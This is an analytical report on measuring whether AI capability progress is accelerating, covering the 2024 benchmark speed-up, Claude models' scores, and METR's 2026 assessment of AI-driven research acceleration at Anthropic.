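The simulation also generates its scores from the same kind of formula that the detection method fits, and real scores follow that formula less closely. In Ho and colleagues' tests on real data, the formula's typical error was about 10 percentage points per benchmark score, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve. Some models are also much better at coding than at mathematics or vision, so their estimated capability depends on which tests they were given.

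The estimated trend depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random benchmarks from the real data, the estimated growth rate varied by about 20% in either direction. They also found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading companies report results than on other benchmarks. This is equivalent to about two months of progress, though the difference could be due to chance. If companies suddenly began to optimise harder for benchmarks, the scores could show an acceleration that was not real.

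Early scores for a new model may also be biased. Epoch AI notes that developers may report only their best results, and it offsets this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. If these checks arrive later than the developers' scores, the newest models will look slightly too good for a while, which is easy to mistake for the start of an acceleration.

Finally, the simulation uses one measurement method throughout, whereas Epoch AI moved the real index to a Bayesian model in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) presents the new model as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty, which should help analysts set a sensible alarm threshold. But they need to recalculate the old scores with the new model before comparing slopes, as with the 1999 change in productivity accounting.

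## The 2024 speed-up in public benchmark scores

The public record contains one real acceleration to compare with these simulations. In 2024, frontier scores on the ECI began to rise almost twice as fast as before, and analysts took one to two years to confirm the speed-up.

### The bend in the index

Epoch AI took the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend and tried 5,000 dates for the bend. The date with the smallest squared error was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

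Epoch AI then repeated the fit on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty in these numbers. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the old rate, 13 to 18 for the new rate, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of new to old. The interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Progress almost certainly sped up, but the date and size of the change are known only roughly.

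The old rate is the weak part of the estimate. Only six of the 17 records came before the bend, and four of those were set within just over three months, ending in March 2022. The other two, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, came over the next two years and scored less than a point apart. These six models account for about four-fifths of the bent line's squared error. More releases won't make the old rate much more certain, because they add no data from before 2024.

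Epoch AI compared the bend with a single straight line using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The BIC favours the bend by a factor of 5.7, which is decent but not conclusive evidence. It would raise an analyst's belief in a break from 20% to 59%, or from 50% to 85%.

Ho and colleagues also worked from Epoch AI's benchmark data and found a break in April 2024. Their slopes convert to about 8 ECI points a year before the break and 17 after it, a ratio of 1.95. That is just under their detection rule's threshold, so the rule did not detect the only real acceleration it has been applied to, even with a year and a half of later data.

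METR's time horizon shows a smaller and later change. Epoch AI puts it at 40%, in October 2024.

### How long it took

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published on 19 March 2025, gave the first hint of a speed-up. It introduced the time horizon and estimated its long-run doubling time at seven months, but noted that this might have shortened to about four months in 2024. The shorter figure was based on about half a dozen models.

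| Milestone | Date | Delay from April 2024 | Delay from October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hint, from METR | March 2025 | 11 months | 5 months |
| Break estimate by Ho and colleagues | November 2025 | 19 months | 13 months |
| Break estimate by Epoch AI, on data to December 2025 | About the end of 2025 | 20 months | 14 months |
| Comparison of eight growth curves by Epoch AI | April 2026 | 24 months | 18 months |

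Statistics explain only part of this delay. For most of 2024, no published scale was long enough to test, because METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and Ho and colleagues published the method behind the ECI that November.

A rough replay of Epoch AI's scores separates the two kinds of delay. It adds the records one at a time, as though the finished index had existed all along. The table gives the factor by which the BIC favours a bend in April 2024 over a straight line after each addition.

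| Latest record | Months after April 2024 | Support for the bend |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 12 | 1.1 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 14 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 16 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 18 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 19 | 5.7 |

One week before o3 came out, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the latest model to set a record, a straight line still fit the scores better than a line with a bend. So even if the index had already been available, the evidence would have started to favour a bend only after a year. GPT-5 Pro then slightly weakened the evidence for a bend, because it beat GPT-5 by only a third of a point. An analyst working at the time would have done worse, because the replay uses scores that Epoch AI calculated using all the later results.

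Recognizing the speed-up late did little harm. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as of September 2024, and the scores it projected for the next year were only slightly below the actual ones. The new rate also stayed fairly steady, so forecasters who adopted it late could still use it.

### Eight curves instead of two

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested for the steadily steepening curve that a feedback loop might produce, which it had not done in its first analysis. It compared eight curves, ordered from slow growth to fast. They included a single straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and all others, and several smooth curves. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

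A flexible curve can always fit past scores closely, so Epoch AI judged each curve by its forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to scores up to June 2024 and measured how far their forecasts were from later scores. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the record. The main measure was the average forecast error over the six months after each cut-off.

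Epoch AI ran this comparison on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three gave strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models produced the best forecasts overall. The line for reasoning models starts with a one-off jump and is two to three times as steep as the line for other models.

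A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. WeirdML may really differ from the other benchmarks, because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, including one that prevents frequent releases from being mistaken for faster progress. But the three metrics don't amount to three independent confirmations, because they all rely heavily on mathematics and programming and include the same models. The best curve also benefits from hindsight, because the idea of sorting models into these two groups came from the events of late 2024.

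Several of the smooth curves forecast almost as well as the separate lines. So two years after the onset, the scores could show that progress was faster than before 2024, but not whether it had settled at a new steady rate or was still accelerating. The second question matters more to anyone worried about a feedback loop.

### Why reasoning models get the credit

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, in September 2024. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after the start of October was a reasoning model.

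The bend in the ECI comes five months before o1-preview's release, and even the latest date in Epoch AI's 90% interval, 19 August, falls before it. This is probably because the method's two lines have to meet, which makes a jump in September followed by faster growth look like a bend in the spring. Epoch AI's later fit avoids the problem by allowing a jump. The true onset may therefore be closer to October 2024, and the shorter delays in the timetable may be correct.

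Epoch AI found the acceleration in mathematics and programming, which also fits the idea that reasoning models contributed to it. Developers train these models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in those two fields. Epoch AI adds that companies were also letting models use more computing power on each question at about the same time, so the term "reasoning models" covers several changes whose effects nobody has fully separated.

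AI doing AI research is a poor explanation for the 2024 speed-up because the models were too weak. In Epoch AI's copy of the METR data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September. Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of progress requires a fourfold to ninefold labour uplift. Models that failed about half of twenty-minute tasks could hardly have provided that much.

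The cause of this speed-up was unusually easy to suggest because companies had announced and named the suspected product. Ho and colleagues could point to it in the same paper that estimated the break. If automated research caused a speed-up, there would be no such announced product to point to.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026 that the 2024 break came from OpenAI. In this account, OpenAI's models began improving faster and overtook the others to become the frontier, while Anthropic's kept improving at their earlier rate. Anthropic's rate of improvement then roughly doubled in late 2025.

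Epoch AI's scores support the first half of this claim. OpenAI's best score rose 2.5 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then nearly 22 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Anthropic's best score rose about 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and about 12 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025.

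nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's later break is the same reasoning speed-up arriving late, and not the work of coding agents. If each company speeds up once, the frontier can look as though it is accelerating again whenever the lead changes hands. One difficulty is that Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The argument therefore needs the large-scale version of the training to have reached Anthropic well after the first version did.

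### Claude Mythos, a single data point

The next dispute was about Claude Mythos. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, less than three months after Opus 4.5, and released Mythos two months later. Todd asked whether progress had begun to accelerate, and the benchmark results seemed to conflict. Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on the ECI, which was on trend, but on Anthropic's own index it appeared to show six months of progress in two.

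A reader pointed out under Todd's article that both results came from the same data, because the outside estimate converted Anthropic's scores to the ECI scale. The results differed because they compared Mythos with different trends. Mythos was well above the trend of earlier Anthropic models, but about where the trend for the whole field would have put the next record. A company catching up with its rivals would produce this pattern.

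The time horizon offered no independent check. Opus 4.6 was slightly above trend at a 50% success rate, and on trend or a little below at 80%. For Mythos, Todd could only infer a horizon from Anthropic's index, and the result was about 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's set.

Todd considered four explanations:

- Mythos was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much bigger model.
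- AI had begun to learn general skills for long tasks, so progress on such tasks would keep accelerating.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

Todd found the first two most plausible and concluded that it was "too early to tell". (Evidence on researchers' productivity also counted against the fourth.)

More scores could have ruled out only some of the possible explanations for the speed-up. If it was a fluke, the next models' scores should fall back to the old trend. If it came from one very large training run, later scores should keep the gain and then rise at the old rate. General skills and faster research would both produce a steeper trend, so no number of benchmark results could distinguish between them.

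Todd proposed waiting for METR's 80% horizon for Mythos and checking whether the next one or two big releases were above trend on the ECI. Mythos was the last model on METR's original plot, so the plot has no later results to show whether it was an outlier.

### The record in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the ECI. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI reports that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but cautions that it is "just one data point".

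Extending the line through the record scores from April 2024 to November 2025 gives a forecast of about 170 for the day Fable 5.2 came out. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about four points above the line, or three months ahead of the trend. The forecast's standard error is about 2.4 points, mostly from scatter in the scores and uncertainty about the slope. If the trend had not changed, a gap this large would occur roughly one time in twenty.

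The speed-up looks smaller over a longer period. The record score rose by about 18 points between November 2024 and November 2025, and by about 20 in the following year. Epoch AI changed its scoring method in between, but the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index the same month. Because two companies reached the same level, a single lucky training run is a less likely explanation. But two models from the same month give almost no information about slope. Their scores fit a one-time jump as well as a change in trend, and only the records of 2027 can distinguish between them.

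Epoch AI's new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain.

### Does a steeper line mean faster progress?

All of this assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement in ability anywhere on the scale. If it doesn't, "twice as fast" has no fixed meaning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability meets this assumption. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

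If every ECI point above 130 counted as half a point, the ranking of the models would stay the same, but the rate after the 2024 break would drop from 15.5 points a year to just under 8, and the acceleration would disappear.

Anthropic's record gives some reason to doubt that points above 130 are easier to gain. If they were, every company's scores should have started rising faster once its models passed 130. Anthropic's models passed it in June 2024, and their scores kept rising at almost the same pace for another year. This is only modest evidence, because the scores from 2023 are imprecise. The interval for Claude 2 is nearly 20 points wide.

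Lewis's objection is harder to answer when applied to what the points mean outside the tests. An analyst can show that models improved faster at the tasks in the index, but this does not show how much more useful or dangerous each point makes them.

Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's scale has an easy stretch, covering tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. This could create a false acceleration, but the timing doesn't fit the one in 2024. The frontier model in March 2023, GPT-4, was already in the stretch, with a horizon of about 5 minutes. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the end of it in October 2024, with a horizon of 30 minutes. The easy stretch therefore made progress look faster before the break, and correcting for it should make the acceleration larger.

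The correction is small. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's plot (R² = 0.996). Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and neither their method nor METR's uses release dates.

Their warning applies to tasks longer than METR's original ones, which went up to about 30 hours. There is no particular reason for longer tasks to follow the same relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is. Another range of easy tasks would look like an acceleration, and a range of hard ones could hide a real acceleration. Analysts interpreting results from METR's new, longer tasks will have to check for both.

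Errors in the human completion times are a smaller worry. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47% but leaves the doubling time nearly unchanged. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, though this possible bias remains untested. If so, the times for those tasks are shorter than an average professional would need, and horizons have grown faster than the plot shows.

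### Running out of hard tasks

Time-horizon estimates have become less precise as models have improved. The upper end of GPT-4's interval is four times the lower end, compared with 11 times for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 times for Opus 4.6. Cotra blames a shortage of very long tasks, many of which also have human completion times that were guessed, not measured. METR's old tasks gave the least precise measurements for the newest models, which are the only ones that can reveal a new break in the trend.

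METR has replaced those tasks, but the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update describes capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". For the update, METR also tested judgement, which automatic scoring handles badly. It asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

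Hong got a similar result when testing six models on real work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee.

The 2024 acceleration was therefore on tasks with checkable answers. AI research also depends on judgement, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, and nobody knows whether models' progress in judgement sped up too. Epoch AI would like to test more areas outside programming and mathematics, but few benchmarks cover enough generations of models to reveal a change in trend.

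## The acceleration at Anthropic, seen from inside the company

Anthropic can follow its own progress more closely than outsiders can, because it scores models it never releases and knows what went into each one. Its models seem to have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. But thirteen months passed before outsiders who had seen the internal data published an assessment, and people still disagree about how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

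### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met if the observed or expected pace of progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause.

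This standard is easier to meet than confirmation followed by attribution, because the company can act on a forecast and AI only has to be a plausible cause. But the baseline is stricter. A company that doubles its pace after a slow year doesn't qualify unless the new pace is also twice that of its best earlier stretch.

### Early signs in the spring

Anthropic published its first Risk Report, an account of the dangers its models might pose, in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in May and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

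In April, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos, describing the new model's abilities and risks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that card, explains how Anthropic builds its own index, the AECI. Anthropic combines data on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with Epoch AI's public data. The two datasets overlap so little that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

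Anthropic looks for an acceleration much as Ho and colleagues did, by comparing the slopes of two fitted lines. With Mythos included, the ratio of the slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the lines. The range is wide because a late break leaves only one or two models to determine the second slope.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credited the gains in Mythos to human research, not AI. It also cites a leak that described Mythos as the first of a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If size explained the jump, later models might return to a slower pace.

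The next release seemed to support that view. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 points above the trend line for the company's earlier frontier models, which rose 13.6 points a year, while Mythos was 5.8 points above it. But Opus 4.7 came out so soon after Mythos that it could hardly have benefited from research done with Mythos's help, which made it a weak test of whether AI was speeding up AI progress.

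### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary, notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models.

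There was also a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate in that version just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

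The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, since an estimate just below two is "not yet" two. But a reader of the public version would have pictured an acceleration well short of a doubling. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for disclosing a lot that it did not have to. METR, which had seen both versions, later judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

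The factor of two in August may also have meant something different from the one in the policy. As Benzinga describes it, Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while the policy compares progress with an earlier period. Suppose AI made research 1.8 times as fast, and new staff and better methods alone had raised the pace by 20%. Progress would then be 1.8 × 1.2, or about 2.2 times as fast as before. In that case, Anthropic could truthfully have written "not yet by a factor of 2" and still have met the first condition of its policy.

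### A rising estimate in the autumn

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that he warned AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI could outpace people's ability to understand and control it.

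The company's estimates rose over the following weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them through the system cards. The company estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, and about 1.7 times in a card for a model in the smaller Haiku line. METR's figure of 1.9 followed in November.

The true pace of progress is unlikely to have changed that much in six weeks. "At least 1.5" is a lower limit, not a best guess, and each new model above the old trend raises the fitted slope. Productivity forecasters similarly raised their estimates year after year in the late 1990s, although the growth rate had changed only once.

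In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies use these filings to warn investors of possible problems, so the wording is probably cautious. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

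### What METR could examine

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for a little over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

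Anthropic also shared measures of pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and of reinforcement learning. It added its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores Anthropic had produced. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. Both had interests in the outcome. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors might welcome faster progress while regulators might not. METR exists to study dangers from AI, but according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read the data wishfully.

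### How much faster

The assessment contains several estimates of the same ratio, the pace since October 2025 divided by the pace before it.

| Estimate | Ratio of new pace to old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 |
| 95% interval around the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 |

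The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3. On benchmarks, Anthropic seems to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some important sources of error. Brinsa explains that it covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models for the fit. It also omits luck in training. If a training run goes unusually well, the resulting model really is better, and even from a perfect measurement of it you could not tell that the next one is likely to be more ordinary.

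We can roughly estimate how much this matters using the noise in the standard example, where each rise varies by 2.5 points. Over six releases, the total gain would vary by about 6 points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15. With that much noise, the true new rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 41 points a year, or 1.1 to 2.7 times the old one. This range only just excludes the possibility that progress did not accelerate.

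The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from a different problem. METR got these figures by changing its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. This is a practical case of Lewis's objection to capability scales. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so a longer series of scores might not narrow the range much. Someone who prefers an assumption that gives a figure near 1.1 can accept every benchmark result and still see hardly any acceleration.

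Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. The second is that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the pooled data a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

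None of these figures shows whether the true ratio is above or below two. The interval around 1.9 implies a standard error of about 0.3. Telling a true ratio of 1.9 from one of 2.0 would require a standard error of about 0.05, and so about 40 times as much independent data. Whether Anthropic has met its threshold is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and will remain so unless the ratio moves far from two.

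### Ruling out a simple jump

Mythos alone could not show whether the trend had become steeper. If growth had risen from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025, a model arriving six months later would be about 7 points above the old trend line. A one-off jump of 6 points would put it in nearly the same place. Anthropic's figure for Mythos, 5.8 points, was consistent with both explanations.

Scores from later models can distinguish a steeper trend from a jump followed by growth at the old rate. By October 2026, the best model would be about 14 points above the old trend line if the trend had steepened, but only 6 points above it if there had been a jump. That 8-point gap is about three times the noise in a single score.

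Many of the models that could show this gap were unreleased. To put them on the same timeline as the public models, METR dated each one from the day it became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Brinsa reports that including them makes a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz also argues that the internal models undermine the idea of a single jump. With only the public models, a reader could defend a step at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress.

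The scores may provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, and dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If chance made that model unusually strong or weak, it would affect both versions' scores, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

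dprkay also found that a compromise fits well: a jump at Mythos, then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. On an old rate of 15 points a year, that is about 25 points a year instead of 29. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no change of slope. It doesn't count against a jump combined with a smaller change, which a new tier of larger models and a moderate speed-up in research could produce between them.

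### Thirteen months from onset to assessment

The table counts from the start of October 2025.

| Event | Date | Months since onset |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos system card, with ratios from 1.86 to 4.28 | April 2026 | 6 |
| Models that METR thinks had plausibly crossed the threshold | 15 July 2026 | 9½ |
| August Risk Report, "not yet by a factor of 2" | 14 August 2026 | 10½ |
| Opus 5.5 system card, at least 1.5 | Late September 2026 | 12 |
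| METR's assessment, 1.9 | 5 November 2026 | 13 |

The July entry comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold at the time. If so, the public learned of it nearly four months late.

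Statistics account for little of those four months. The private August report already contained figures from which METR could derive a ratio of 1.97, slightly above its own later estimate. So ten and a half months after the onset, people inside the company had roughly the result that outsiders published in November. METR's eleven weeks of work took up most of the time in between. For comparison, the CUSUM in the standard example took about ten months to detect a doubling.

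Outsiders who had access only to released models were further behind. When Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it still described the result as a single data point above the trend.

The October 2025 start date is an estimate based on a year of later scores. If something else started the acceleration and AI gradually replaced it as the cause, the part due to AI began later and was noticed in less than thirteen months.

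### How much of it was AI

METR treated the cause as a separate question and answered it with much less confidence. It did firmly rule out growth in computing power for training, which Anthropic had not scaled up fast enough to explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, that share would mean that without help from AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain. It also thought that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since. That fits Anthropic's earlier statement that people, not AI, deserved the credit for Mythos.

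The interviews pointed in more than one direction. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to cost a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that AI had made it practical to test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. (In informal polls they put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which METR regarded as very loose evidence.)

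Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted the evidence behind it. METR acknowledged that this leaves people relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, though he accepted that they made the work harder to check.

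METR and McCandlish might have been expected to differ, so their agreement adds some support to their conclusion. But it is not a second confirmation, because both were interpreting the same evidence.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) challenges the 80% figure from outside Anthropic. Training compute goes into the models a company intends to use, while R&D compute runs the experiments that lead up to them. METR's finding about training compute does not settle how much R&D compute contributed. Tadepalli argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more R&D compute. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share below half.

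The argument uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If labour and R&D compute both grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the combined logarithmic gain and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in those proportions would put AI's share at 44%. Tadepalli adds that the conclusion doesn't depend on this exact formula.

It does depend on how much R&D compute grew. An incentive to buy more compute is not evidence that Anthropic did. R&D compute was presumably already growing before October 2025, so only growth beyond that earlier rate could help explain an acceleration.

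The share of the acceleration due to AI also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra computing power because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, progress would have sped up less without AI, and METR's higher share seems right. But if a government limited R&D compute, part of the acceleration would disappear even though the AI systems stayed the same. Tadepalli is considering this second case and concludes that the lower share favours rules restricting R&D compute.

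### Could it have happened without AI's help?

nostalgebraist poses a more basic challenge, arguing that Anthropic sped up late, when it finally adopted large-scale reasoning training. If AI had sped up research on top of the reasoning gains, the frontier should have accelerated twice and now be moving at about four times its pre-2024 rate. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, about a year apart. nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit AI agents with Anthropic's doubling when nobody credited them with OpenAI's.

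OpenAI's models kept improving at their faster pace for at least a year after 2024, when AI was too weak to help much with research. So a company can sustain a doubled rate of progress for a year without automating research, and Anthropic's continued fast pace in late 2026 isn't by itself evidence that AI is the cause.

METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and its training compute in each area. If the company had simply started putting far more compute into reasoning training, the data should have shown it. A better use of the same compute would be harder to spot. Whatever METR found on the subject is not public.

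A milder version of this objection is that Anthropic was catching up. METR itself notes that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it is. As a rough check, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 143.5 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, some 7 points below the trend line for the whole field, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 fifteen months later.

| Part of Anthropic's gain, August 2025 to November 2026 | ECI points |
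|---|---|
| Growth at the field's earlier rate of 15.5 points a year | 19.5 |
| Closing the gap to the field's trend line | 7 |
| Moving ahead of the line | 4 |
| Total | 30.5 |

The total is about 24 points a year, twice Anthropic's earlier pace of about 12, so released models show about the same ratio as the AECI. But it is only 1.6 times the field's earlier rate, and most of the excess came from catching up. If the "fastest sustained rate" in the first condition of Anthropic's policy means the best that any company had managed, Anthropic's released models fall well short of doubling it.

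But catching up itself needs an explanation, which may be that Anthropic's researchers had better AI than their rivals did.

### What later scores could settle

The explanations make different predictions for 2027, some of them easy to test and others not.

| Explanation | Anthropic's models | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | Stay fast while AI's help keeps growing, and may speed up further | Speed up as those companies use similar AI |
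| Reasoning training arrived late | Settle at the new rate | No second speed-up |
| Mythos jump and a smaller change of slope | Rise about 25 AECI points a year instead of 29 | No prediction |
| Catching up | Slow to roughly the field's pace | No change |

A slowdown after catching up should be the quickest to see. If Anthropic's growth fell from 29 points a year to about half that, its models would score about 7 points below the current trend within six months. The compromise with a jump at Mythos would take much longer to test, because after a year it differs from METR's main estimate by only about 4 points, not much more than the noise in a single score.

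A further increase in Anthropic's pace would be hard to explain by reasoning training that was already in use. A steady pace could result from that single change in training, or from AI speeding up research by taking over more of it while new ideas get harder to find, so that the two effects cancel out.

Other companies offer a better test of nostalgebraist's argument, because they also have coding agents and moved to reasoning models earlier. OpenAI's scores so far give the argument some support. Its best score rose by nearly 22 points in the fifteen months before GPT-5, and by about 24 in the fifteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied Fable 5.2. OpenAI's pace therefore increased by about a tenth, while Anthropic's doubled. But these figures cover only released models. At Anthropic, the evidence that distinguished a steeper trend from a jump came from unreleased models,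 and OpenAI's unreleased models could change the comparison in the same way.

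## Whether measures of the research process give earlier notice

Faster research affects benchmark scores only after a company has used the results to train a model. Measures of the research process change earlier, such as how much code people write, how many experiments they run and how much faster they think they work. These measures should also change by larger factors than the scores, because even a large speedup of researchers by AI speeds up progress only a little. But most are hard to interpret, and outsiders see few of them soon enough to get earlier notice.

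### From labour uplift to the pace of progress

Cotra calculates how much faster software would have to improve for overall progress to double. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the software, so their growth rates add. If software accounted for half of earlier progress and training compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software accounted for two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

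Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally for software progress, so multiplying labour alone by u speeds up progress by √u. A software speed-up of 2.5 to 3 therefore requires a labour uplift of about 6 to 9. Cotra's range for the uplift starts lower, at 4, because Anthropic's acceleration may be smaller than a doubling and AI may have caused only part of it.

With s for software's share of earlier progress, the whole conversion is

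pace = 1 + s(√u − 1).

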